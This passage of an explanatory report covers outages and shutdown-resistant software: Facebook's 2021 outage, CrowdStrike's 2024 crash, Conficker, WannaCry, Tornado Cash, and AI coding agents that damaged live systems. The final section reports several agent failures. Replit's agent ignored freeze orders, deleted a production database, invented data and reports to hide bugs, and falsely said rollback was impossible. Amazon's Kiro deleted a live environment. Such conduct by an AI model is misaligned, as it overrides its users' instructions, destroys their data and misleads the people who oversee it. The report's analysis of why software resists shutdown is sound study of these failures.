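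Perrow's partial answer is that most accidents in any industry come from ordinary failures of single parts, so overall accident rates are a poor test of a theory about rare combinations of failures. But that makes the theory hard to test at all. Perrow also concedes, in a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they had accidents.

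Their other main point, that coupling is largely something engineers choose, is more useful for computer systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow agrees that designers can loosen a system, and he recommends building in separate modules, so they disagree mainly about how many dangerous systems can be made safe this way. Computer systems look like good candidates. A working limit at Knight would have cut SMARS off from the market as soon as something went wrong. AWS is making similar changes by capping how much capacity a load balancer can withdraw when health checks fail and slowing the intake of new work when queues grow long.

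Automatic brakes can cause harm when other people depend on the systems they stop. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share values fell by $1 trillion in under half an hour after an automated program sold a very large block of futures contracts. Delays at the New York Stock Exchange then made prices look unreliable, and many trading programs shut themselves down as a precaution. According to Min and Borch, these shutdowns made the fall worse because they removed buyers when they were most needed. Pauses on the New York exchange did not help, and prices recovered only after the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in those futures contracts for five seconds. At Knight, a brake would have held back some genuine customer orders along with millions of unintended ones.

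## Facebook in 2021 and CrowdStrike in 2024: security measures that slowed repair

Amazon's engineers had to fix some of their own tools before they could fix the database. Facebook's engineers had a worse version of this problem on 4 October 2021, when a mistake during maintenance cut off Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp worldwide, along with the tools and connections the engineers would have used for the repair. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Neither failure was an attack, but security measures meant to stop attackers slowed both repairs.

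### How Facebook disappeared from the internet

Facebook's data centres exchange data over a private network called the *backbone*, which has tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Smaller facilities around the world connect the backbone to the public internet. Facebook's engineering account, by its infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan, describes how the two came apart:

1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the backbone's available capacity disconnected the whole backbone instead.
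2. Facebook had an audit tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.
3. The smaller facilities lost contact with the data centres. These facilities also house Facebook's name servers, the machines that answer DNS queries about its addresses.
4. Name servers tell the rest of the internet how to reach them through the border gateway protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes. Facebook had set its name servers to withdraw these announcements if they could not reach a data centre, and they all did so.

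The name servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

The withdrawal rule makes sense when one facility fails, because users then go to another that works. When the backbone went down, every facility failed the same test at once. A cap on withdrawals, like the one AWS adopted for its load balancers, might have kept some of the engineers' tools working. It would not have restored the apps, because the data centres were still cut off.

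Outside experts criticized the first two steps. "No single act should have this level of consequence," the security researcher Fred Cohen said in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* Johnny Young, formerly of IBM, inferred that a hacker who got into the network could have taken all of it down with a single router command. If he is right, Facebook had protected its routers well against people with physical access to them, but much less well against a bad command from inside the company.

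### Hard to enter and hard to modify

Engineers would normally have investigated over the network, but it was down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their internal tools. Facebook's *out-of-band access*, a separate way into a system for use when the normal network fails, was also down, and Janardhan does not say why. A backup route that relies on the same cables or name servers as the main network will fail when they do.

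Facebook then sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to get into, and the company had designed the hardware and routers inside to be difficult to modify even for someone with physical access. Setting up the secure access procedures took extra time, and the engineers could not confirm the cause or reconnect the backbone until that was done. The outage started at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and lasted until the evening.

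Restarting was also risky. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's staff knew how to bring the load back gradually because they had run regular "storm" drills, in which they took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline, although they had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

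Janardhan admits that hardening Facebook's systems against unauthorised access slowed the recovery from what he calls "an error of our own making". He still thinks much better day-to-day security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million. Even if hardening caused half of the delay, it cost the company roughly $30 million that day. An intruder who could reprogram Facebook's routers might easily do more damage than that, so Janardhan's position that the hardening is worth a slower repair is plausible. But he doesn't estimate how much of the delay came from hardening, or how many attacks it prevents.

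The $60 million also leaves out losses outside Facebook. People in many countries who use WhatsApp in place of text messages lost their usual way to reach each other, and small businesses lost a day of advertising. Facebook chose how secure its data centres should be, but its users suffered much of the harm from the slow repair. The locked buildings mattered only because both remote routes had failed. Better out-of-band access might have shortened the outage without making the buildings less secure, although Facebook would then have had another access route to protect.

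### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike sells a security product called Falcon, which runs a program, the sensor, on customers' computers to watch for attacks. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent the sensors small files, called Rapid Response Content, that described suspicious behaviour to look for. These files did not go out in stages, and customers could not delay them.

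CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor could for the first time detect misuse of named pipes, a Windows mechanism that lets programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could examine, but the code supplied values for only 20.

This did no harm for almost five months. Every pattern in that time had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to look up the missing value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had the same wildcard.

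On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that did specify the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program compared the new file with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory and treated that as the address of some text. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. The Morris worm got in through a similar bug in finger, which also failed to check a length, but CrowdStrike says attackers could not have exploited this one.

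As CrowdStrike stresses, the file was configuration data, not code. This probably helps explain why the company released such files with fewer precautions. But bad data in a privileged program can crash a computer as easily as bad code, so the distinction was a poor guide to which updates needed care.

### Why one file could stop a computer from starting

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and has complete control over the machine. Ordinary programs run outside it, in *user mode*, where Windows can close a faulty program and keep running, but a fault in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

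Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. Software in the kernel can see activity across the system, and some kinds of monitoring run faster there. It can start early enough to catch malicious programs that load before ordinary software. It is also harder to tamper with, even for an attacker or a disloyal employee with administrator privileges.

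CrowdStrike designed Falcon's *driver*, the part that runs in the kernel, to load early in Windows startup so that malware could not load first. Whenever an affected computer restarted, the driver read the faulty file, and the computer crashed at the next event involving a named pipe. This often happened before administrators could log in and remove the file.

Microsoft argues that security companies can keep most of these advantages with much less code in the kernel. A small driver can collect data and block attacks, while a user-mode program handles updates and reads the content files. With that design, the missing value would probably have crashed only the user-mode program, which Windows could have restarted.

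### 78 minutes to withdraw the file, days to repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file reached 8.5 million devices in that time. This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

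Replacing the file protected computers that connected later, but it did not remove the copy already on a crashed computer's disk. A crashed computer could repair itself only if it started, connected to the internet and downloaded the good version before crashing again, which some did. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines and to use a network cable, because Wi-Fi takes longer to connect.

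The other machines generally needed a person to repair them. The usual fix was to start Windows in *safe mode*, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. This was simple, but staff had to repeat it on every computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If only a tenth of the estimated 8.5 million affected machines needed 15 minutes of work each, the repairs would have taken more than 200,000 hours.

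Disk encryption slowed the repair further. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, protects the data on a stolen laptop. A technician who starts a laptop in an unusual way to get at its files is doing what a thief would do, so BitLocker may require a 48-digit recovery key, unique to each machine. Forrester's *The CrowdStrike Moment Calls For A Redefinition Of Business Resilience* describes a week of "endlessly typing BitLocker recovery keys". A company that kept its keys on a Windows server running Falcon might have had to repair that server before it could unlock its other machines. The outage did not affect the internet company Akamai, but its chief information officer told Fortune (2024) that, after seeing what other companies went through, Akamai was considering automating the unlocking of its own machines.

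CrowdStrike introduced faster, automated repairs on 22 July. The next day it added its own faulty file to Falcon's list of known threats, which allowed some machines with good connections to recover by themselves. Rented cloud servers were easier to fix, because an administrator could attach a crashed server's disk to a healthy one and delete the file from there.

By the afternoon of 24 July, nearly six days after the release, more than 97 percent of Falcon's Windows sensors were online. The figure reached about 99 percent on 29 July, after nearly 11 days, and CrowdStrike says a difference of 1 percent from week to week is normal. These percentages probably make the recovery look better than it was, because they include sensors on machines that never crashed. If Falcon ran on 25 million Windows computers, for example, the missing 3 percent would be 750,000 machines, or about 9 percent of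 those that crashed.

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights in five days, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion, according to Raconteur.

### What Microsoft and CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the bug within weeks and began releasing content files in stages. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), its sensors could also detect repeated crashes and switch a computer into safe mode without human help. Customers can now set a slower update schedule for their most important machines or keep them on a particular content version.

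Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that security companies in its partner programme must release updates gradually and test their plans for handling incidents. It also introduced *quick machine recovery*, which lets Microsoft repair computers that cannot start by sending a fix through a small recovery system, separate from the main copy of Windows. In late 2025, Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reported that the recovery system would start using a computer's existing network settings, first for wired connections and later for company Wi-Fi.

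Quick machine recovery is on by default for home users, but organisations have to turn it on themselves for the computers they manage. CrowdStrike's update hit computers of this kind, so a company has to decide whether to use the feature before an outage happens. Caution is reasonable, because a channel that can alter a computer before Windows starts would be very useful to an attacker, and a faulty repair could spread through it as widely as CrowdStrike's file did.

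The larger project was to move security software out of the kernel. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released a platform that lets security products monitor and block activity from user mode, while Windows does the work in the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* says Windows can also recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in early 2027, but says this will "augment" protection in the kernel. The company had argued in 2025 that kernel access was still critical because attackers exploit legitimate drivers to operate there too.

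CrowdStrike has an obvious interest in keeping its access, but independent experts share some of its concerns. In a CIO Dive article published before the platform's release, the consultant Jeff Tang says that security software in user mode runs at the same level as the malware it is trying to stop, so each can disable the other. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows architecture, warned that software in user mode is notified of a new program only after it has started, which may be too late. The finished platform seems to address at least part of Yosifovich's objection, because it lets products block events as well as observe them. Tang's objection is harder to settle until the products have faced real attackers.

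### When the owner looks like an intruder

A security control that cannot tell an owner from an intruder in an emergency delays both. Passwords and badges normally identify the owner, but in an emergency the systems that check them may be down. The owner may also be behaving strangely, by turning up unannounced at a data centre or starting hundreds of laptops from USB sticks. The administrator whose login codes came from the server she was locked out of had the same difficulty. Similarly, backup power keeps a data centre running through a blackout, but also when someone cuts the mains to stop a machine. The delays at Facebook and CrowdStrike were side effects, whereas the Conficker worm and the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash were deliberately built to resist shutdown.

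How long the delay lasts depends largely on whether the owner's proof of identity still works after the failure. Anyone who had the right key at hand could unlock a BitLocker drive immediately. But attackers also have a reason to steal a proof that works when everything else is broken.

Break-glass accounts, which are emergency logins that bypass the normal checks, show this most clearly. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, protects its own systems with its own security products, so a failure of its network can take away the tools for repairing it. InfoQ (2026) reports that such circular dependencies had slowed its response to past outages. Only a handful of people had break-glass access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup login routes for 18 key services, though each is also a possible way around the normal login. More than 200 of its staff took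 part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each person with emergency access has a 50 percent chance of being reachable when needed, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance per year of stealing any one person's login. If all these chances are independent:

| Who can open the emergency route | Owner can get in when needed | Attacker can get in within a year |
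|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 people | 97% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 50 people | over 99.9% | 39% |
| Any 2 of 10 people together | 99% | 0.4% |

Increasing the number of people with access from five to 50 helps the owner a little and the attacker a lot. Requiring any two of ten people is better for the owner and worse for the attacker than requiring any one of five, so a company can sometimes improve both its own access and its security. Real figures would be worse because the chances are not independent. One convincing fake email can fool several people, and an outage that takes down a company's messaging makes everyone harder to reach.

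Staged releases are safer but slower. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 percent of the machines it reached, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release there. But Heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* notes that customers who wait for updates are also later to recognise the newest attacks. Attackers can target those who wait longest. In July 2024 a delay would have done little harm, because the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and an hour or two would probably have been enough to expose the fault. The same delay could do much more harm during a fast-moving attack.

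Companies also have to release every kind of change that can do damage in stages. After outages in late 2025, Cloudflare decided to require controlled rollouts for configuration changes, as it already did for software. Before its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike had also staged its software releases but not its configuration updates.

Rehearsals can reveal in advance which systems depend on each other. Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, described BellJar, a tool that runs its infrastructure code under worst-case conditions to find out what each system needs to recover. But in June 2026, Meta's engineers said at @Scale, a conference on large computer systems, that major outages were so rare that staff hardly ever used the recovery tools, so the company had made regular drills mandatory.

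Drills give attackers fewer new ways in than the other remedies do, because the emergency tools exist with or without drills. But drills also train people to follow unusual instructions quickly, and attackers can imitate those instructions. Within four days of CrowdStrike's faulty update, criminals were distributing a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software. Drills should therefore include checking that the repair instructions are genuine.

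## Conficker and Tornado Cash: software built to resist shutdown

Unlike Facebook and CrowdStrike, the makers of Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, deliberately made their software hard to stop. They wanted to keep control of millions of other people's Windows computers. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, went further and removed their own control too. Both programs follow fixed rules and contain no AI.

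### How infected computers found Conficker's makers

Conficker got into computers mainly through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks before Conficker appeared. Its makers could then send the infected computers further programs to do anything from mailing spam to attacking other networks. A group of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners is called a *botnet*.

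A botnet's weak point is the place where it collects its orders. Older botnets used a few dozen fixed domain names, and defenders had learned to block them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, describes how Conficker got around this:

1. Every day, each infected computer ran a fixed calculation that produced 250 random-looking domain names.
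2. It tried to contact the names on the list, every three hours in the first version.
3. The makers could run the same calculation in advance, register any one of the names and put a file there.
4. The infected computers downloaded the file, checked that it came from the makers, and ran it.

Blocking one day's domain names didn't stop Conficker, because the next day's list was new. But anyone who worked out how the list was calculated could predict the names, and several researchers soon did.

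A defender who registered one of the names could count the computers that contacted it, but could not make them remove the worm. Conficker's makers signed each file with a secret *private key*, and every copy of the worm carried the matching *public key*, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, found that Conficker rejected any download that failed this check. Software companies protect their updates in the same way.

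### A new version for each countermeasure

The makers released five main versions in under five months. Researchers disagreed about the labels, and those below come from the research institute SRI.

| Version | What defenders had done | What the makers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A, November 2008 | Blocked the fixed domain names of older botnets | 250 new names a day under five endings, such as .com and .org |
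| B, December 2008 | Cut off a website from which A downloaded a file for locating computers geographically | B carried its own copy of the file, and also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords |
| B++, February 2009 | Began registering all of the daily names | B++ could receive updates without contacting a domain |
| C, March 2009 | Kept blocking the names for A and B | 50,000 names a day under 110 endings, and direct contact between infected computers |
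| E, April 2009 | Blocked C's names too | E reached computers through the direct contacts |

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) of SRI estimate in *Conficker C Analysis* that C kept as little as 15 percent of B's code. They describe the new name list as a possible "direct retort" to the blocking. C also ignored a server's numeric address if another name had already led to it that day, so defenders who pointed thousands of names at one server would see each infected computer only once a day.

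C was much harder for an owner to remove. It turned off Windows updates and deleted the restore points that the owner could have used to return the computer to an earlier state. It disabled safe mode, which technicians later used to repair the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed. It also shut down any of 23 security and repair programs when they started. C closed the Windows flaw that had let Conficker in, but left a way for other copies of the worm to enter.

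Conficker's makers followed security research closely. Version B computed a file's digital fingerprint with a method that a team at MIT had published weeks before. When the team corrected a bug in the method, the makers made the same correction in version C.

The direct contacts mattered most in the long run. They formed a *peer-to-peer* network, in which computers exchange files with each other and need no central server. A second SRI report, *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), describes how an infected computer searched the internet for others. When two of them connected, they compared the version numbers of their latest files. The one with the older file received the newer one, checked the makers' signature and offered the file to the next computer it connected to. C carried no list of other infected computers that defenders could have used to find them.

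Such a network can spread a file quickly from a single computer. If each computer with the file passed it to one randomly chosen computer every hour, a million computers would have it within a day or two.

### Blocking every name

Defenders had tried once before to stop a botnet by registering its domain names before it could use them. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye did this to a spam botnet called Srizbi, but after about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and Srizbi's makers took back control.

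The effort against Conficker also began with one small company, Support Intelligence, paying the fees. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the company was registering 500 names a day and asked for help in January 2009. Piscitello worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN waived its fees, and the companies that run .com and the other endings agreed to block the names. Microsoft, antivirus companies and academics joined them to form the Conficker Working Group. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the makers' arrest. A new version of Conficker, B++, appeared four days after the group's announcement.

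Conficker C's list of domain names was due to take effect on 1 April, which gave the group less than a month to reach the organisations that ran 110 domain endings, most of them national ones such as .uk and .br. Some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello notes that waiting even a day for one can make blocking pointless when the list changes daily. Some names on the lists already had owners, including Southwest Airlines, whose site faced a flood of visits from infected computers on 13 March until the airline redirected the address.

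The makers needed only one unblocked name, so defenders had to block them all. In March the defenders missed a few of B's names, and many computers were upgraded to C as a result. The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another. If defenders missed three that month, and the list had 250 names a day throughout, they failed despite blocking more than 99.9 percent of it.

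At the same error rate, a list of 50,000 would have about 19 gaps every day. C's makers paid a price for the longer list, though. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single gap would reach about 1 percent of them per day:

share reached through *n* open names ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/50,000)^500.

Conficker's makers would have needed about 70 open domain names to reach half of the infected computers in a day. But one open name would have reached about 1 percent of them, which in a large botnet is thousands of machines, and the makers could have used those to pass a file to the rest.

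Nothing happened on 1 April, although newspapers and television had predicted trouble. The makers had written the date into the worm, a choice Piscitello calls "not very clever", so the group had been able to prepare and had blocked all the names.

### Contained but not removed

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and all but one considered the working group at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. Porras and colleagues reported in September 2009 that, as far as they knew, no computer with version A had managed to upgrade.

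The working group kept the makers from reaching computers with versions A and B, which were the great majority, but not from reaching those with C. A week after the quiet 1 April, the makers used the peer-to-peer network to send out version E, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software meant to frighten people into paying for it. According to Porras and colleagues, defenders had no way to hinder updates sent this way.

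It is also hard to know how much worse things would have been without the working group. Outsiders did not know what the worm's makers had planned, and the Rendon Group observes that the makers did not seem to have tried their hardest. The publicity may have scared them off. After version E, they sent nothing more that the working group could detect.

Members were much less satisfied with the attempt to clean infected computers, and some called it an "absolute failure". In October 2009, a year after Microsoft's patch, about seven million computers still had Conficker. The group could see them connecting but could not send them a removal program without the makers' key. Several members worried that a hostile government might hijack the botnet, which they thought a capable organisation could do with considerable effort. In practice each owner had to act, and many did not know that anything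 was wrong. Conficker was harder to notice than the Morris worm, which had overloaded its hosts, because it used little computing time.

Owners cleaned many of the infected computers. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 computers a day, including some it had infected before. The total had roughly levelled off by later that year, so owners must have been cleaning or replacing computers at a similar rate. With five million infected computers, that would be 1 percent a day, enough to halve the total in ten weeks if the worm had stopped spreading. But Conficker's A and B versions kept looking for new victims without needing orders. From 2009 on, neither the worm's makers nor its opponents could direct most of the botnet, and it continued to spread.

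*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million computers were still infected six years after the working group took over the domains. Conficker's makers had long since abandoned them. If the number had fallen steadily from six million, it would have halved about every two years and four months, which is closer to the pace at which people replace old computers than to that of an emergency response. The researchers looked for an effect from national clean-up campaigns in countries such as Germany and Australia and found none. According to The Register (2015), much of the difference between countries came from broader conditions, such as how many people used unlicensed software.

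### WannaCry's unguarded switch

WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, was more destructive than Conficker but easier to disarm. It was *ransomware*, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Before encrypting anything, it tried to contact a nonsense domain name that nobody owned. If it got an answer, it left the files alone. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the domain while studying the worm, and found that this stopped the encryption wherever WannaCry could reach the domain.

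WannaCry's makers may have meant the domain check as a test for sandboxes. Researchers often study malicious programs in a sandbox that answers every request, so an answer from a domain that doesn't exist suggests that the program is in one. WannaCry checked only whether it got an answer, not who sent it, so anyone could stop it by registering the domain for a few dollars. If WannaCry had required a signature, as Conficker did, registering the domain would not have stopped it.

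The switch did not end the outbreak. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins writes that WannaCry spread to between 3 million and 16 million systems but encrypted a couple of hundred thousand. On those figures, it encrypted between one in 80 and one in 15 of the systems it infected. He says the worm never stopped spreading, and that a new web server connected to the internet today will still receive its attacks. The switch works only while somebody keeps the domain registered and working.

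### A program its developers cannot change

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public record of transactions, or *blockchain*, copied on thousands of computers around the world. Ethereum also stores programs, called *smart contracts*, that run whenever someone sends them a transaction. Tornado Cash is made of these programs, so everyone who keeps a full copy of Ethereum also keeps a copy of Tornado Cash, and nobody had to break into their computers to put it there.

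Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what that person receives and spends. Tornado Cash hides the link between the address that sends money and the address that receives it. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool along with a coded version of a secret number. Later the user gives the program a mathematical proof that they know the secret number for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the program pays 1 ether to a new address. If a thousand people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer with no other clues has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. This is as useful to thieves as it is to people who don't want strangers to know their salary.

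If an ordinary business handled money this way, the authorities could seize its server, order it to freeze its customers' money, or demand that whoever has the administrator's key change the program. None of these would stop Tornado Cash's main pools. Ethereum has no main server, and if one computer is switched off, thousands of others keep running the same program. No company holds the customers' money, because the program keeps the deposits and pays them out itself. The developers had an administrator's key at first. In 2020, after a public procedure in which more than a thousand volunteers helped generate the program's final cryptographic settings, they transferred the administrator's role for the main pools to an address for which nobody has a key. Conficker could still be controlled by one group of people, but nobody can change or stop these pools.

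Some parts of the service still depended on people. Most users reached the pools through a website. Many also needed a *relayer*, a third party that submits the withdrawal for a fee, because a new address has no ether to pay the transaction cost. In 2022 one relayer was Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company that later helped the government investigate Tornado Cash, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

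### Sanctions against code

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Sanctions normally work through intermediaries such as banks, which freeze the target's accounts. In this case they made Tornado Cash's pools harder to reach, as the website went offline for a time and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests to the pools. Use fell, but the pools kept running.

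Many of the parties that assemble Ethereum's blocks (the batches in which it records transactions) also began leaving out transactions with Tornado Cash, but this had little effect. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if 80 percent of blocks exclude a transaction, it is recorded after five blocks on average, or one minute. At 99 percent, the average wait is 20 minutes. Only near-unanimous refusal would stop the transaction. A collective shutdown is possible in principle, as Ethereum's users showed in 2016 when they agreed to rewrite the record to undo a large theft. But it would take broad agreement among people in many countries, and the 2016 decision split users into two rival networks.

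Users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons. The court held that unchangeable smart contracts are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude anyone else from using them. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

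The developers' inability to control the pools therefore protected the pools from sanctions. The ruling covered only code that nobody can change, so a developer who keeps a key for emergencies is easier to sanction than one who throws it away. This incentive is bad for anyone who may later need to correct or stop a program. However, the court was interpreting a 1970s statute, and Congress could change the wording.

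### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The government also prosecuted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, accusing him of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the sanctions charge is that he kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022. By then he could not alter the main pools, so the charge depends largely on the surrounding services he and his colleagues still ran, such as the website.

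Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him in September 2025. She heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled by 25 August, when she set the retrial on the two remaining charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison. The existing conviction carries up to five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group that supports him.

The fund argues that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. Storm's lawyers also cite a 2026 Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. That comparison is stronger for the pools, which work the same way for everybody and which Storm could not shut off, than for a website that he could have closed or changed. Congress has also considered protecting developers, and members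 of both parties introduced a bill to do so in February 2026.

A conviction might deter other developers, but it would not affect the pools. Bitcoin Fog, an older service for hiding payments, was different because customers had to trust its operator, Roman Sterlingov, with their bitcoin. Arresting the operator of such a service can end it. An appeals court upheld Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

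### What makes simple software hard to stop

Software like this is hard to shut down mainly because of three design choices: many copies, no central point to shut down, and commands that only certain people can give.

| | Central point | Who could give it orders | What worked against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WannaCry** | One domain name | Anyone who registered the name could stop the encryption | Registering the name, then patching and cleaning computers |
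| **Conficker A and B** | 250 names a day for each | Its makers | Blocking the names, cleaning computers |
| **Conficker C** | None needed | Its makers | Cleaning computers |
| **Tornado Cash pools** | None | Nobody | Restricting the website and other ways in |

Each of these choices is fairly easy to deal with on its own. If a program accepts commands only from its makers but runs on a single accessible computer, somebody can stop it by unplugging that computer. WannaCry had millions of copies, but they all looked up the same domain name. A peer-to-peer network without signatures would spread a defender's removal program as readily as its makers' files. When a program combines all three choices, its opponents have to deal with the copies one at a time, and any copy they miss may produce more.

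None of the three features is suspicious in itself. CrowdStrike's product runs in millions of copies and needs a secure way to receive updates, and Amazon ran separate Enactors so that no single failure would stop them all. A law against these features would ban much of what makes ordinary software reliable.

Conficker could not invent a response to the blocking, so each improvement had to wait for its makers to notice the problem and write new code. That gave defenders time to study each version, and Conficker stopped changing when its makers lost interest. Researchers used the 2026 experiments with self-copying programs to test whether AI could remove this dependence on people.

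The remaining remedies target the computers, routes and people around a program. Cleaning a computer removes that copy for good if the owner also blocks the route it used to get in, but millions of owners would have to do this. Blocking domain names or websites can work within weeks, but it has to continue for as long as the program survives. The people fighting Conficker grew tired of this work, and by the end of 2009 some national registries had said they would stop helping.

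Arrests can stop the people who write new versions. The encyclopedia entry *Conficker worm* says police arrested four men in connection with it, one of whom went to prison for four years. In theory, an arrest could also have led investigators to Conficker's private key, which would have let them send every reachable copy a signed order to delete itself. The Tornado Cash pools have no such key, so an arrest could not give investigators the same control over them.

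## AI coding agents that damaged live systems in 2025 and 2026

AI coding agents have damaged live systems by deleting things their users had given them the means to delete. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a customer's live database and wrongly told him that he could not restore it. In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted part of a cloud service, which then failed for 13 hours. Amazon blames badly set permissions and calls the involvement of AI a coincidence. In the best-documented case, in April 2026, an agent deleted the live data of a small company called PocketOS in nine seconds.

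### Replit's agent and the ignored freeze

Replit's customers describe the program they want in plain English, and an AI agent writes it and puts it online. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, used the service to build an app with records of executives and their companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts about the project. On 18 July he complained that the agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and reports, and then he found the database empty.

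Lemkin had ordered a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it nevertheless ran a command called "db:push". Developers commonly use a command of that name to make a database's structure match their code, which can delete tables. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use, although Lemkin had assumed there were two. He lost the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

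The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because an AI model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of its reasons. If the database did look empty before the command ran, something else may have gone wrong first. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been building with Replit for only nine days.

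The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's beginner documentation already said a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may simply have been mistaken. Either way, the false statement nearly led him to lose data that he could still recover. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the statement if he had known what he learned later.

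On 20 July Lemkin ordered another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He could stop using the agent, but he could not make it observe a freeze while he used it, because the freeze was only a request in a conversation and Replit's software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". Within days he announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

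### Kiro and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times first reported the Kiro incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. In mid-December, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers. The engineers would normally have asked a second person to approve the changes, but this time they did not.

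Amazon published a reply that disputes the newspaper's interpretation more than its facts:

- The cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and not AI.
- The same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through a manual action.
- The event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer enquired about the interruption.
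- AWS has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, because it tries to learn from small incidents too.
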